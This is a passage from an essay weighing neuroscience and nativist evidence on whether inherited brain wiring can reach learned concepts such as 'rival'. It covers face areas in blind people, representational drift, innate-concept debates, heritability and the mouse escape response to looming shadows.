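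These findings conflict less directly with the masked-carer experiment than the two papers' titles suggest. The monkeys couldn't learn from seeing other monkeys' faces, while blind people have touched faces. Neuroskeptic makes this point in *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* and notes that Ratan Murty and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the preference is innate. Both species may need some experience of faces, with connections guiding what is learned to the usual place in the brain, whichever sense it comes through.

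Other researchers have found similar results with hearing. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) describes scans of 14 people born blind as they listened to sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and objects, and concludes that visual experience is not the origin of the cortex's preferences for these categories. For *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (2022), Arbel, Heimler and Amedi trained blind adults to recognise faces using a device that turns images into sound. The adults' fusiform gyrus, the fold that contains the face area, then responded more to faces than to other things conveyed by the device. Plaza, Renier and colleagues found a similar result with simple drawings of faces in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023). Makin and Krakauer add that the area for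 body parts responds in blind people when they feel a hand or recognise a posture.

So Turner's claim that functional areas are dramatically different looks wrong for faces and bodies, but it has more support from language. In *“Visual” Cortex Responds to Spoken Language in Blind Children* (2015), Bedny, Richardson and Saxe compared 19 blind and 40 sighted children aged 4 to 17, and found that the "visual" cortex of even the young blind children responded to sound. This mostly seems to add territory to the usual language network. *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing* reports that the usual network remains very similar in blind people. Lab Manager's *A Brain Fingerprint* reports that the primary visual cortex's pattern of connections also varies among people born blind.

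The added territory could still make an inherited wire respond to the wrong things. A 2024 preprint, *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses*, compares 20 adults born blind with 28 sighted adults. Written words and faces activated separate parts of the left hemisphere in the sighted group, but responses to language and to the touch of a face overlapped there in the blind group. A wire from this patch on the left would respond to faces in both groups, but in blind people it would also respond to much speech and Braille. The preprint suggests that the patch may have an inherited bias towards anything useful for communication, which is a broader category than faces.

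Even if blind people's maps were as different as Turner supposes, that would show only that a circuit which checks a place in the visual system isn't necessary for caring about people. The circuit could still exist and contribute something in sighted people. Blind people might come to care about others through voices and touch, while sighted people rely on vision as well. The cute-face detector that Turner accepts would be useless to someone born blind, and blind people presumably grow fond of babies anyway, but he rightly doesn't take this as evidence that sighted people lack the detector.

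The scans show where the brain processes the shape and sound of faces, but they are much weaker evidence of where it stores what a blind or sighted person knows about people. That knowledge is the concept of a person that Turner's hypothetical circuit was supposed to detect, so it would be a mistake to treat the face area as the concept's location.

### Neurons and firing patterns

A prediction accurate to within a millimetre or two still leaves many neurons to choose from. The cubes of tissue in the word-area study were 2 millimetres across. If the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons in 600 cubic centimetres of grey matter, each cube contains about 200,000 of them. An ordinary scan can't show which neurons within a cube respond to which word or face.

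Even at the scale of cubes, the pattern of activity was partly specific to each child. When the MIT researchers used one child's responses to predict another's, the match was 0.25 on a scale derived from the correlation coefficient, compared with 0.69 between two halves of the same child's data. Errors in lining up differently shaped brains must explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

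Recordings from single neurons show how specific learned content can be. In patients awaiting epilepsy surgery, researchers have found *concept cells*, neurons in the medial temporal lobe that may respond to one celebrity in many different photographs and to the celebrity's written name. The genome didn't assign those neurons to those celebrities.

Different people's codes may still share a pattern of similarities between concepts, even if the neurons involved differ. Makin and Krakauer describe a comparison of how distinguishable the activity patterns for pairs of categories were in sighted people looking at pictures and in blind people listening to sounds. Categories with similar patterns in one group tended to have similar patterns in the other. This fits Turner's suggestion that different brains may converge on similar abstractions. But shared similarities don't give a fixed wire anything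 to connect to. Suppose *x* and *y* are the firing patterns for two concepts, and a second brain uses the same patterns after a rotation *R*. The rotation preserves the distance between the patterns, so the concepts are related in the same way. But in the second brain, a wire with fixed weights *w* carries *w*·*Rx* instead of *w*·*x*, which could be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign.

The same difficulty can arise within one brain over time. In *representational drift*, the set of neurons that respond to something, or the strength of their responses, gradually changes although the animal's circumstances and behaviour stay much the same. Carl Schoonover and colleagues, in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), recorded from neurons in mice for several weeks while presenting the same odours. On any one day, the researchers could tell from the activity which odour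 the mouse was smelling. But when they trained a linear classifier, which computes weighted sums of the neurons' activity much as the wire *w* does, on the first day's recordings, its accuracy was close to chance after 32 days.

Responses to an odour kept drifting even when the researchers made it important by pairing it with a shock. Daily exposure to the same odour slowed the drift, but the drift sped up again when the exposure stopped. A mouse presumably copes with changes in the olfactory cortex because the circuits that receive its signals keep adjusting. Inherited wiring with fixed weights couldn't adjust, so at this rate of drift it would become useless within weeks.

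The olfactory cortex may be an extreme case, since it has no orderly map of odours like the visual cortex's map of the visual field. Drift also affects the fine code more than the region. Neurons in the olfactory cortex keep responding to odours, and the face area doesn't turn into a word area from one month to the next. A connection that summed activity across a whole patch of cortex might therefore work for years, but it would lose any information that depends on which neurons in the patch were active.

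### Whether the cortex starts out empty

Learning from scratch is a stronger claim than premise 3, and much of this evidence bears on it too. Byrnes's version includes an inherited large-scale layout, so it is consistent with a word area or face area in a predictable place. A working face patch in an animal with no experience of faces through any sense would count against it. The macaques raised without faces are the closest anyone has come to this test, and the results favour Byrnes's version.

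Some descriptions of the hypothesis claim more than it needs. In Asterisk, Marblestone compares the cortex to an untrained network with equal potential to learn to drive a car or to produce language. Makin and Krakauer reject anything like equal potential, and the connections of the future word area suggest that they are right about whole regions. Years before a child reads anything, a particular patch on the left side of the brain is much better placed for reading than its neighbours are, but the same scans found no sign of any knowledge of letters. Maps of the cortex can't settle whether babies start with some knowledge of objects, number or other minds.

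Marblestone cites counts of cell types in support of Byrnes. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews several atlases of the mouse brain, which classify neurons by the genes active in each cell. The parts of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum mostly reuse the same cell types, with modest local differences. In these learning regions, the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons, while in the hypothalamus and brainstem it grows faster.

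Chen and Macosko explain the difference by what the regions have to do. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles in the head to contract in sequence, at a moment that won't interrupt a breath. An animal can't safely learn this by trial and error, so the genome has to specify a dedicated circuit. Chen and Macosko argue that dedicated circuits need distinctive cells. A learning region can improve by adding copies of the same unit, as the human cortex seems to have done since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. What a piece of cortex represents would then depend mostly on its inputs and training.

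This is reasonable evidence that the genome doesn't specify a separate programme for each patch of cortex. It doesn't independently confirm Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring their version of the two subsystems and thank him for help during the writing. Their article is also a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The atlases come from several laboratories and don't depend on his theory.

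A bigger weakness is that the number of cell types is a poor measure of how much wiring a brain inherits. Neurons of one type can connect differently according to their position along a chemical gradient, which is how fibres from the eye form an orderly map in the midbrain. A cortex with few cell types could in principle inherit a lot of structure of this sort. The counts still make it less plausible that the genome reserves a population of cortical cells for "colleague" or "rival", since such cells would probably have to differ from their neighbours in a way the atlases could detect.

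The evidence fits a cortex that inherits its connections between regions, its sensory maps and its learning rules, and gets most of its high-level content from experience. This is close to Byrnes's hypothesis. But the experiments can't exclude weak biases within a patch. The evidence for learning from scratch is also stronger for faces and words, which researchers have studied directly, than for the social concepts that matter most to the argument.

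### What a wire from a region could carry

This simple calculation is also the author's own. Suppose an inherited wire adds up the activity of a patch of *n* neurons and divides the total by √*n*. Suppose also that any face raises each neuron's activity by *m* on average, and that a particular face further raises the activity of some neurons and lowers that of others by a typical amount *s*, in a pattern that depends on the person's experience. Any face then contributes *m*√*n* to the signal, while the variation between faces is only about *s*, however large the patch is.

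With 200,000 neurons, √*n* is about 447. If *m* is only a tenth of *s*, the signal that some face is present is about 45 times as large as the typical variation between faces. In a real brain, neurons don't vary independently, so the ratio would be much smaller. But the wire would still pick up what faces have in common and lose most of what distinguishes them. Any remaining difference would favour different faces in different people, so natural selection couldn't act on it.

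Such a wire might nevertheless respond to an imagined face, which a detector connected to the retina can't do. Kanwisher notes that imagining a face can activate the fusiform face area, so a parent who pictures a baby asleep in the next room might send a weak "face" signal to an innate circuit. This would weaken Turner's claim that the genome can reach sensory input but not thoughts. None of these researchers looked for such an inherited connection, so at present it is only a possibility. The predictable layout could also help less directly, by limiting which parts of the cortex a learned readout has to search.

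The wire could signal to an innate circuit that something face-like is present or in mind, but not that the face belongs to a rival. The scientist's rival for a promotion looks much like her other colleagues, and his picture would raise the activity of her face area about as much as a stranger's would. If she read his name on a shortlist, her word area would respond as it does to any other name. If he withdrew his application and became a friend, she would feel quite differently about him, but the wire from her face area would carry almost the same signal as before.

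## The objection that the key concepts are innate

Animals competed for mates, food and rank long before there were humans or promotions, and those that failed to react to a rival probably left fewer descendants. *Nativists*, who think that much of the mind's content is inborn, conclude that evolution must have given people some concept of a rival, whatever experience adds to it. They agree with Byrnes and Turner that such motives depend on concepts. Byrnes and Turner infer that inherited wiring can't connect to these concepts, because people learn them. Nativists start instead from the view that the motives are inherited, and infer that people can't learn all of the concepts.

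### From motives to concepts

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, turn this into a general argument against the view that people learn everything by the same all-purpose procedures. It runs roughly as follows:

- (A) People reliably do things that helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, such as choosing nutritious food over poison.
- (B) To do this, they must value some outcomes more than others.
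- (C) The senses can't detect the value of an outcome, so an all-purpose learning procedure can't discover it by observation.
- (D) Evolution must therefore have built in a core set of procedures for assigning value, with different procedures for different areas of life.
- (E) A procedure can assign value to something only if it can recognise that thing.
- (F) Therefore, evolution must also have built in the concepts that these procedures need.

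Premise C adapts David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Tooby and colleagues chose it partly to block a reply that opponents of the linguist Noam Chomsky could always make. Chomsky had argued that children hear too little speech to work out grammar without inborn help, and his opponents could reply that the patterns were in the speech and that some future learning procedure would find them. This reply doesn't work for value, because a man's wife may be sexually attracted to him while his daughter is averse to the idea, and a learner couldn't tell from his appearance which reaction was right.

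To support D, they imagine someone who chooses foods for their kindness and friends for their flavour. They also think a theory of learning should predict what people fail to learn. An all-purpose learner in an American city should come to fear cars, stoves and stairs, but children there more often fear snakes, spiders, the dark, wild animals and skeletons. Snakes and the dark are good examples, but skeletons are less convincing, since that fear seems more likely to come from stories than from any danger skeletons posed to our ancestors.

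The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* classifies this position as *massive modularity*, the view that the mind consists of many distinct systems for dealing with particular problems our ancestors faced. Tooby and colleagues accept the label if it means only that the brain has many more evolved specialisations than most researchers have assumed.

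Byrnes can accept everything up to D. His Steering Subsystem is a set of inherited procedures for assigning value, and he doesn't think it is simple. In 2022 he guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes or wants. The argument therefore works against a learner with no inherited values, but Byrnes never proposed one. He and the nativists disagree about what follows from E.

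### How much the motive has to recognise

Tooby and colleagues use snakes as an example. For natural selection to make people avoid snakes, the brain needs a way to detect snake-like things. It also needs to register how far the snake is from the person or her child, and to increase the fear as the distance shrinks. An individual that sees another member of its species show fear of a snake becomes more afraid of snakes, but a similar display toward a rabbit has no such effect.

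They conclude that motives and concepts had to evolve together, and that it is a mistake to assign knowledge to one system and value to another. Byrnes's two subsystems could still exist despite this apparent challenge, because two systems can evolve together without sharing their concepts. An innate circuit could have its own crude way to recognise a snake and judge its distance, while the cortex learns separately that some snakes are harmless and that pythons are not venomous.

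Tooby and colleagues themselves accept that the inherited part can be very crude. They expect evolution to supply only a *minimal sufficient specification*, the simplest machinery that can recognise something by a feature it has reliably had. For example, they suggest that the circuit for sexual attraction might in principle need just one inherited sensory cue to tell the sexes apart, plus a setting for which sex to pursue, even though adults know a great deal about men and women. They think that real attraction uses many more criteria. The system could then build a richer template from the examples that the cue had sorted. This is an innate detector followed by learning, which is one of the indirect routes that Byrnes and Turner leave open.

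Their definition of "innate" further narrows the disagreement. They call something innate if it develops reliably across the species' normal range of environments, whether or not it is there at birth, and they deny that genes alone encode it. By this definition, a person can learn an innate concept. The concept "mother" is innate if every child who has a carer forms it, even if each child stores it in different neurons. So F, in their sense, is compatible with the premise that only experience determines a concept's address and code.

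They also suggest that representations carry tags, such as "snake" or "own child", which the motivational procedures use to select what to act on. Tags would solve the address problem in a computer, where a program can find every record tagged "urgent" without knowing in advance where each is stored. In a brain, a tag has to be a physical state, such as activity in a particular group of neurons, and something has to turn it on at the right time. A detector can turn on the "snake" tag while a snake is in view. But when a man at work thinks about his daughter, the signal has to travel from his concept of her to the "own child" tag, along a connection that can't have been specific to her before he learned who she was.

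The husband and father example raises the same difficulty. The man looks the same to both women, so their reactions must depend on each woman's history with him. Tooby and colleagues propose that the brain keeps a variable for how closely related another person is, which depends partly on how long the two lived together as children. They distinguish this variable from the concept of kinship that people can talk about, and say the brain could hold two different values for the same relative, one for avoiding incest and one for deciding how much to help. The genome could build such a variable and connect it to an innate circuit. But its value would have to change when a woman switched from thinking about her brother to thinking about a stranger, so her brain would still have to link each person she knows to the right value.

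Tooby and colleagues also give the example of a sexual rival, but it is harder to see what cue could identify one. A rival looks like anybody else, and he is a rival because of what he and somebody's partner want. Tooby and colleagues give a good reason to think that the jealousy circuit gets information about rivals from somewhere, but they don't show that people inherit the connection that carries it.

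### Three meanings of "innate concept"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held the far stronger view that nearly every concept expressed by a single word is innate. As Japola-DesVergnes (2013) summarises it, he thought a concept must be either innate or acquired through concept learning. He took concept learning to be hypothesis testing. For example, somebody might learn the word "glorp" by guessing that it means a red square, but only if she can already think about redness and squares. In his view, learning can therefore combine old concepts but can't produce a *primitive* one, which has no parts, and he thought nearly all single-word concepts are primitive.

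Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, point out that the concepts Fodor held to be innate would include those of linguine, carburettors, beatniks and quarks. He proposed that such concepts lie unused until the right experience triggers them. Few other nativists have accepted this view, and Fodor later abandoned it.

Fodor's argument is about which concepts a mind can acquire, not where the brain stores them. Byrnes and Turner would be wrong if the genome reserved particular neurons for "colleague" and experience only switched them on, because an inherited connection could then reach those neurons in advance. But a concept could be innate without having a fixed location, just as two computers can come with the same file stored at different places on their disks. Other programs find the file through an index, and a brain would need some equivalent.

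In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey describes a more modest kind of innate concept. She argues that infants begin with a few systems of *core cognition*, for things such as objects, agents and number. Each has innate *input analysers*, which pick out a class of things in what the infant perceives. She thinks children can also create new primitive concepts, which aren't combinations of the innate ones, through *bootstrapping*. For example, they learn to recite "one, two, three" and only later work out what the words mean. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the Building Blocks Model*, agree that people can learn new primitives, but they think bootstrapping is only one way to do it and is itself several processes.

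An input analyser is a detector, possibly a sophisticated one. Since the genome builds it, the genome could also connect its output to an innate circuit. The output could then signal to that circuit that an agent is nearby. Carey thinks core cognition operates throughout life, so this could continue in adulthood. But the signal would not distinguish the scientist's rival for promotion from her friends, since they are all agents.

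An innate disposition to acquire a concept requires even less. Laurence and Margolis suggest that people might have a special-purpose system for learning about food. It would help children learn what to eat without their inheriting the concept of pasta or of a bonbon. Even if this system always stored what it learned in the same patch of cortex, a wire from that patch would have the same limits as one from the face area, and its signal would barely differ between pasta and bonbons. To make a child want one more than the other, the system would have to link each food to its value as she learned about it.

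### What people start with

The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis defend nativism in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024). They give seven arguments that many concepts are "either innate or acquired via rationalist learning mechanisms". Such a mechanism is specialised for a particular subject, such as number or kinship. In the last part of the book, they argue against Fodor's version of nativism.

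In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) respond to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who thinks infants have six innate systems of core knowledge. They say it doesn't much matter whether these systems contain concepts, since philosophers disagree about what a concept is. On some definitions, a representation is a concept only if the thinker can freely combine it with all her other concepts, which is not true of the representations in Spelke's systems. They think the *acquisition base* matters more. This is everything unlearned in the mind, from which people acquire all their concepts. Empiricists think it consists mostly of sensory and motor representations and general-purpose learning mechanisms, while nativists think it also includes specialised learning mechanisms and abstract representations.

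It is unclear whether this makes Byrnes a nativist or an empiricist. He describes the cortex much as an empiricist would. But Margolis and Laurence say that a nativist's acquisition base might include particular motivations, biases in attention and links between innate systems, and Byrnes's Steering Subsystem seems to provide all of these. By their standard, he could reasonably call himself a moderate nativist and still hold that no innate connection refers directly to the concept "colleague".

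The two camps also overlap in other ways. Spelke and Kinzler observe in *Innateness, Learning, and Rationality* (2009) that nothing can learn without some unlearned ability to detect and analyse its inputs. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, whose *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) is a well-known attack on inborn knowledge, agree that an enormous amount of behaviour is innate, though they use the word differently. They allow that the midbrain may contain some primitive innate representations, but think the cortex organises itself through experience. Byrnes proposed a very similar division about 25 years later.

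Laurence and Margolis's argument from neural wiring bears most directly on addresses. They describe an experiment by Verhage and colleagues on mice with a mutation that stopped their neurons from releasing neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between cells. The mice died at birth, but until then their brains developed almost normally. The neocortex had its usual layers, and bundles of fibres had grown to the correct targets.

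Laurence and Margolis also draw evidence from people with unusual brains. A boy known as EB lost his left hemisphere to surgery at the age of two and a half but recovered much of his language within two years. By 14 he was processing language in the matching areas of the right hemisphere, as children can after an early stroke. In people who went blind early in life, a part of the visual cortex that normally represents where things are seen represents where sounds and touches come from. Laurence and Margolis conclude that experience changes the brain only within limits that are largely innate.

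The mouse experiment is good evidence that the genome can connect one brain region to another without experience, which any inherited connection to a concept would require. But the mice had no learned concepts for such a connection to reach. The findings from EB and the blind participants are further evidence that a region's general function is predictable, but they provide no evidence about individual neurons.

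Critics object to this kind of nativism for different reasons. The philosopher Jesse Prinz denies that any concepts are innate, and Ellis and Solms rule out even an innate device for acquiring language. Spelke thinks that too many innate concepts would make learning harder, because a child would have too many combinations to consider. Margolis and Laurence reply that adults have far more concepts than infants do and still learn. They add that a child with no sense that things could be otherwise would struggle to form any concept of what might have been. They may be right that learners need a lot of help, but an innate ability to think about possibility would not determine where the brain stores a later concept such as "colleague".

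### Heritability

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller drew on genetics to criticize *shard theory*, Turner and Quintin Pope's account of how people's values develop from simple innate rewards. The theory relies on Turner's claim that the genome can't access learned concepts.

The *heritability* of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that genetic differences account for. Miller argued that human values are heritable and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise as people grow up. He thought it should fall instead if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped the rest. He also cited brain-imaging evidence of genetic influence throughout the brain, not only in its older reward circuits.

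Byrnes replied that he finds twin studies convincing and sees no conflict with his view. Suppose Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but nobody mentions such ideas during her sheltered childhood. She won't be authoritarian as a child, but may become so as an adult once she hears the arguments. People with similar innate rewards would gradually come to live similar lives, so heritability should rise with age. Some drives also change as the body matures, as the sex drive does at puberty. The brain-imaging results also fit his view, since he thinks the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly innate.

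He also gave the example of someone who likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani. No gene refers to the river, but genes that affect her sense of beauty, her curiosity or how fast she learns could make her like it more. So could having had her first kiss there.

Jealousy could be heritable whether or not the concept of a rival is innate. Everybody might inherit a detector for sexual rivals, with genetic differences making it more sensitive in some people. Or everybody might learn to recognise rivals, with genetic differences affecting how much distress follows. In either case, suppose the genetic differences contribute a variance of 4 to scores on a jealousy questionnaire and experiences that twins don't share contribute 6 (both numbers are invented). Heritability is then 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. If the genetic effects add up, identical twins' scores will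 have a correlation of 0.4. Fraternal twins' scores will have a correlation of 0.2, because they share about half of the genetic variation. A twin study would find the same two correlations in either case.

An innate concept could also have no effect on heritability estimates. If everybody inherited exactly the same rival detector, that detector would explain none of the differences between people.

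Miller's better objection doesn't depend on heritability. He argued that the genome never needs to locate a concept in an adult brain, because genetic variants build slightly different animals and natural selection keeps the ones that do well, even if no scientist can follow the steps in between. He thought Turner's reasoning would equally prove that genes can't build a spine or a cochlea. He also cited jumping spiders, whose extra backward-facing eyes detect predators, as a case where evolution has in effect hardcoded a fear of death.

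Miller is right that evolution doesn't need to understand what it builds. A spine, though, forms in the same place in every embryo because the chemical signals that guide its growth are there every time, so a mutation that improves a mother's spine can improve her child's. But if a mutation happens to connect a circuit to the mother's learned concept, it won't help a child whose concept involves different neurons. The spider's eyes are sensory detectors, which Turner accepts. Turner agreed that evolution has made people good at avoiding death, and replied that his claim was only about a circuit for detecting the thought of death. By then, Miller thought they agreed on most points.

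### What would tell the views apart

Turner then asked whether anyone would notice the difference between a world where evolution can act directly on abstract concepts and one where it can't. In both, people would fear predators, love their children and resent their rivals, and these tendencies could be universal, heritable and present from an early age.

Recordings from neurons could test whether such a concept is innate. Mice from an inbred strain have almost identical genes, and a mouse that keeps losing fights to another mouse has good reason to recognise the winner. If the genome contained an address for "a mouse that beats me", the same identifiable cells should represent this category in every mouse of the strain, and those cells should connect to the innate fear circuits before the first fight. If Byrnes is right, the cells should vary from mouse to mouse, and the useful connections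 should develop only after the mouse has learned who beats it.

Another experiment would distinguish a rich innate concept from a detector. Researchers could raise animals without exposure to a certain predator or anything like it, then show them the real predator with its most obvious cue hidden, such as a snake with its body covered, and a crude dummy with only that cue. An animal with a rich innate concept should react to the real predator, provided it could still see or smell enough of it, and should soon lose interest in the dummy. An animal with only a detector should ignore the real predator and run away from the dummy.

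## What innate circuits can detect without the cortex

Most laboratory mice flee or freeze the first time they see a black disc expanding on a screen, a crude imitation of a predator. Inherited wiring can respond to the disc, though not to a concept such as "colleague", because the cells that first register the disc are in predictable places.

### Why the senses are an exception

Premise 3 fails for the other senses as well as for vision. Genes specify the receptor proteins that make a taste cell respond to bitter chemicals, and the nerve fibre that carries the cell's signal leads to a predictable cluster of neurons in the brainstem. The genome therefore determines both the address (these fibres) and the code (more firing means more of the chemical) before the animal has tasted anything. A cell's position on the retina determines which part of the visual field it covers, and its fibre grows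 to a matching position on a map in the midbrain.

Byrnes points out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* that taste and smell, like vision, seem to send separate inputs to his two subsystems. Taste signals go to the cortex and also to a nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Some smells seem to reach the innate circuits through a separate, obscure pathway. Byrnes thinks this duplication makes sense, although the neuroscientist David Linden has cited it as an example of clumsy design by evolution. A mouse has to flee from hawks, and its visual cortex might not learn a pattern for expanding dark blobs, so it needs a second, cruder detector. It also needs the cortex, because no hardwired detector could have evolved for the smell of one particular tree.

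### From the eye to the escape

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a small nest in one corner. After ten minutes of plain grey, a black disc appeared overhead. It grew from 2 degrees of visual angle, about the width of a thumb at arm's length, to 20 degrees in a quarter of a second, 15 times over. Most of the ten mice ran to the nest, and the rest froze. Three set off within a quarter of a second, before the disc had finished growing.

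Small changes to the display could stop mice from running. No mouse ran when the disc appeared on a screen under the floor. None ran within a second when a white disc grew, when a disc darkened without growing, or when a white disc shrank and its dark surroundings closed in. A black disc that grew at a tenth of the speed didn't trigger escape either. *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023) describes another experiment, in which mice escaped in 75% of trials with the disc overhead but in 53% with it at the side, where they also took about four times as long to start.

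Researchers have traced much of the pathway:

1. In the retina, *transient OFF-alpha ganglion cells* fire when their part of the visual field suddenly darkens. Each covers only about 10 degrees, and *Retinal Electrical Synapses Prime Neighbor Cells to Amplify Looming Related Threat Signals* (2026) proposes that electrical connections prepare neighbouring cells to respond as the shadow spreads.
2. Their fibres carry the signal to the superior colliculus. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, recorded from one class of neurons there in anaesthetised mice and found the strongest response to a ball on a collision course with the eye.
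3. The colliculus connects through a single synapse to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that starts the escape, according to the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*. Other fibres lead to the parabigeminal nucleus, also in the midbrain, and to part of the thalamus.

Shang and colleagues showed the disc to 58 mice that had never seen it. Forty-four ran and then froze, and 14 froze at once. The runners started running after an average of about 154 milliseconds. Stimulating the route to the parabigeminal nucleus produced running followed by freezing, while stimulating the route to the thalamus produced only freezing. When the researchers silenced either target, the behaviour associated with the other predominated.

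Good evidence shows that particular retinal cells help detect threats, but no single type seems to be solely responsible. The experiments in *Specific retinal neurons regulate context-dependent defensive responses to visual threat* (2024) destroyed the alpha cells of some mice. Compared with about 8% of the other mice, about 40% of these froze instead of entering an available shelter, so they could still detect something. *Molecular mechanism establishing the OFF pathway in vision* (2025) reports that mice without the gene *Lrfn2* have weaker looming responses in their OFF-alpha cells. This links the detector to the genome, although the gene seems to help build the eye's general channel for darkening and not anything specific to predators.

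In mice, the cortex appears to change the strength of the response to looming but not which stimuli evoke it (Zhao, Liu and Cang, 2014, *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses*). The pathway fits Byrnes's division less neatly where the thalamus passes the signal to the amygdala, which he now assigns to the learning side. An inborn reaction that runs through a structure supposed to start out empty is awkward for his account, although the direct connection to the periaqueductal grey avoids the problem.

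### Proxies and their errors

All of these cells respond to a *proxy* rather than to hawks themselves. A proxy is a detectable cue that usually accompanies the thing that mattered for survival.

A circuit that detected only the size of a dark image and how it changed could not tell an approaching bird from a smaller, slower beetle closer to the eye. An object of width *w* at distance *d* covers an angle *θ*, where tan(*θ*/2) = *w*/(2*d*). A bird 20 centimetres across covers 2 degrees at 5.7 metres and 20 degrees at 57 centimetres. To match the growth of Yilmaz and Meister's disc, it would have to cover the distance between those points in a quarter of a second, at about 21 metres per second, which is a plausible speed for an attack. A beetle 2 centimetres across, flying from 57 centimetres away to 5.7 at a tenth of that speed, would cover the same angles in the same time.

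Byrnes's example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is a detector for venomous spiders. He supposes that it evolved because such spiders were dangerous but responds only to simple patterns of shape and movement. It therefore fires at centipedes and harmless spiders, and misses a venomous spider that looks unusual and keeps still. The detector can't use the brain's knowledge about spiders to correct these errors, because that knowledge is in the cortex.

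Natural selection can favor a circuit that raises many false alarms if a miss is harmful enough. Suppose that ignoring a real attack reduces a mouse's fitness 1,000 times as much as running unnecessarily. If *p* is the probability that a shadow is a predator, running is the better response when 1,000*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/1,001. The mouse could run from nearly a thousand harmless shadows for every hawk and still be better off than if it never ran.

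The right threshold depends on where the animal lives. In *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) compared laboratory-born mice of two closely related deer mouse species, one from dense vegetation and one from open fields, where running may make a mouse easier to see. When the disc contrasted moderately with the background, 24 of 25 mice from the vegetation species escaped, compared with 6 of 28 from the open-field species. Neurons in the superior colliculus were about equally sensitive to contrast in both species.

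The two species differed further along, in the periaqueductal grey. Stimulating neurons there made the vegetation species speed up, but not the open-field species. Suppressing those neurons delayed the vegetation species' escapes enough to match the open-field species' timing. Evolution seems to have changed how the mice respond to the shadow without changing how they detect it.

### Gull chicks and cardboard hawks

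Before anyone could record from these circuits, ethologists used dummies to work out which cues animals responded to. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot near the tip of the parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In the 1940s, Niko Tinbergen counted how often newly hatched chicks pecked at model heads and found that a bill with a spot drew far more pecks than a plain one. He and Albert Perdeck later found that a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a realistic head. The chicks apparently had no mental picture of a parent, since the realistic head would have matched it better than the rod.

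Textbooks usually say that the chicks liked a red spot best, and the biologist Carel ten Cate and his colleagues confirmed this when they repeated Tinbergen's experiment with a fairer procedure. But in Tinbergen's original counts, as ten Cate pointed out in 2009, the chicks had pecked slightly more at black. Tinbergen had shown the red-spotted model more often than the others, suspected that the chicks had grown used to it, and adjusted the figures after a further test. His later accounts left out the adjustment. Jack Hailman made a more important correction in the 1960s, when he studied laughing gulls. His newly hatched chicks pecked about as readily at a model of another species as at one of their own, and became more selective only after their parents had fed them for some days.

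Turkeys' fear of a hawk-shaped silhouette depends on how often they have seen it. In the 1930s, Niko Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz moved a cardboard silhouette above young birds. It looked like a hawk with a short neck and a long tail when it moved in one direction, and like a goose with a long neck and a short tail when it moved in the other. The hawk alarmed the birds more, which suggested that they inherited something like an image of a hawk. Wolfgang Schleidt later tested turkeys that had never seen a bird fly overhead, and they reacted to both shapes. They then became less afraid of whichever shape he showed them often, so turkeys that often saw the hawk were more alarmed by the goose.

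This is *habituation*, the gradual weakening of a reaction to a repeated, harmless event. Outdoors, geese pass overhead more often than hawks, so an inherited wariness of things in the sky would be enough to produce Tinbergen's result. The birds may also have a weak inborn preference, since Helmut Mueller and Patricia Parker reported in 1980 that the heart rates of inexperienced ducklings varied more in response to the hawk, but they inherited much less than their behaviour had suggested.

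### Lehrman's objection

Lehrman had warned about this kind of result in his 1953 critique of Lorenz. He complained that people rule out one obvious way of learning a behaviour and then stop asking how it develops. Kuo's account of pecking, for example, starts before hatching, when the beating heart pushes the embryo's head up and down. Lorenz replied that an inexperienced animal's behaviour often suits things it has never met, and that this fit must come from natural selection if it doesn't come from learning. Both points seem right but incomplete, since a behaviour shaped by natural selection may still need particular experiences to develop.

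Escape from the disc depends partly on experience. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, tested mice of different ages that had never seen the disc. At 16 days, soon after their eyes open, 11 of 12 never escaped, though some froze or startled. The escape rate was about 18% at three weeks and 66% at four. Mice kept in the dark during their fourth week escaped in only 22% of trials, compared with 54% for mice kept in similar boxes with normal lighting. But the dark-reared mice froze more often, in 30% of trials compared with 8%, so they had evidently noticed the disc.

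Housing may matter too. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory during the study. Mice kept at Harvard always ran, but some kept at Caltech froze. The mice were also 8 to 12 weeks old and had probably seen keepers' hands come down from above many times, so the disc was probably not the first large object they had seen approaching from overhead.

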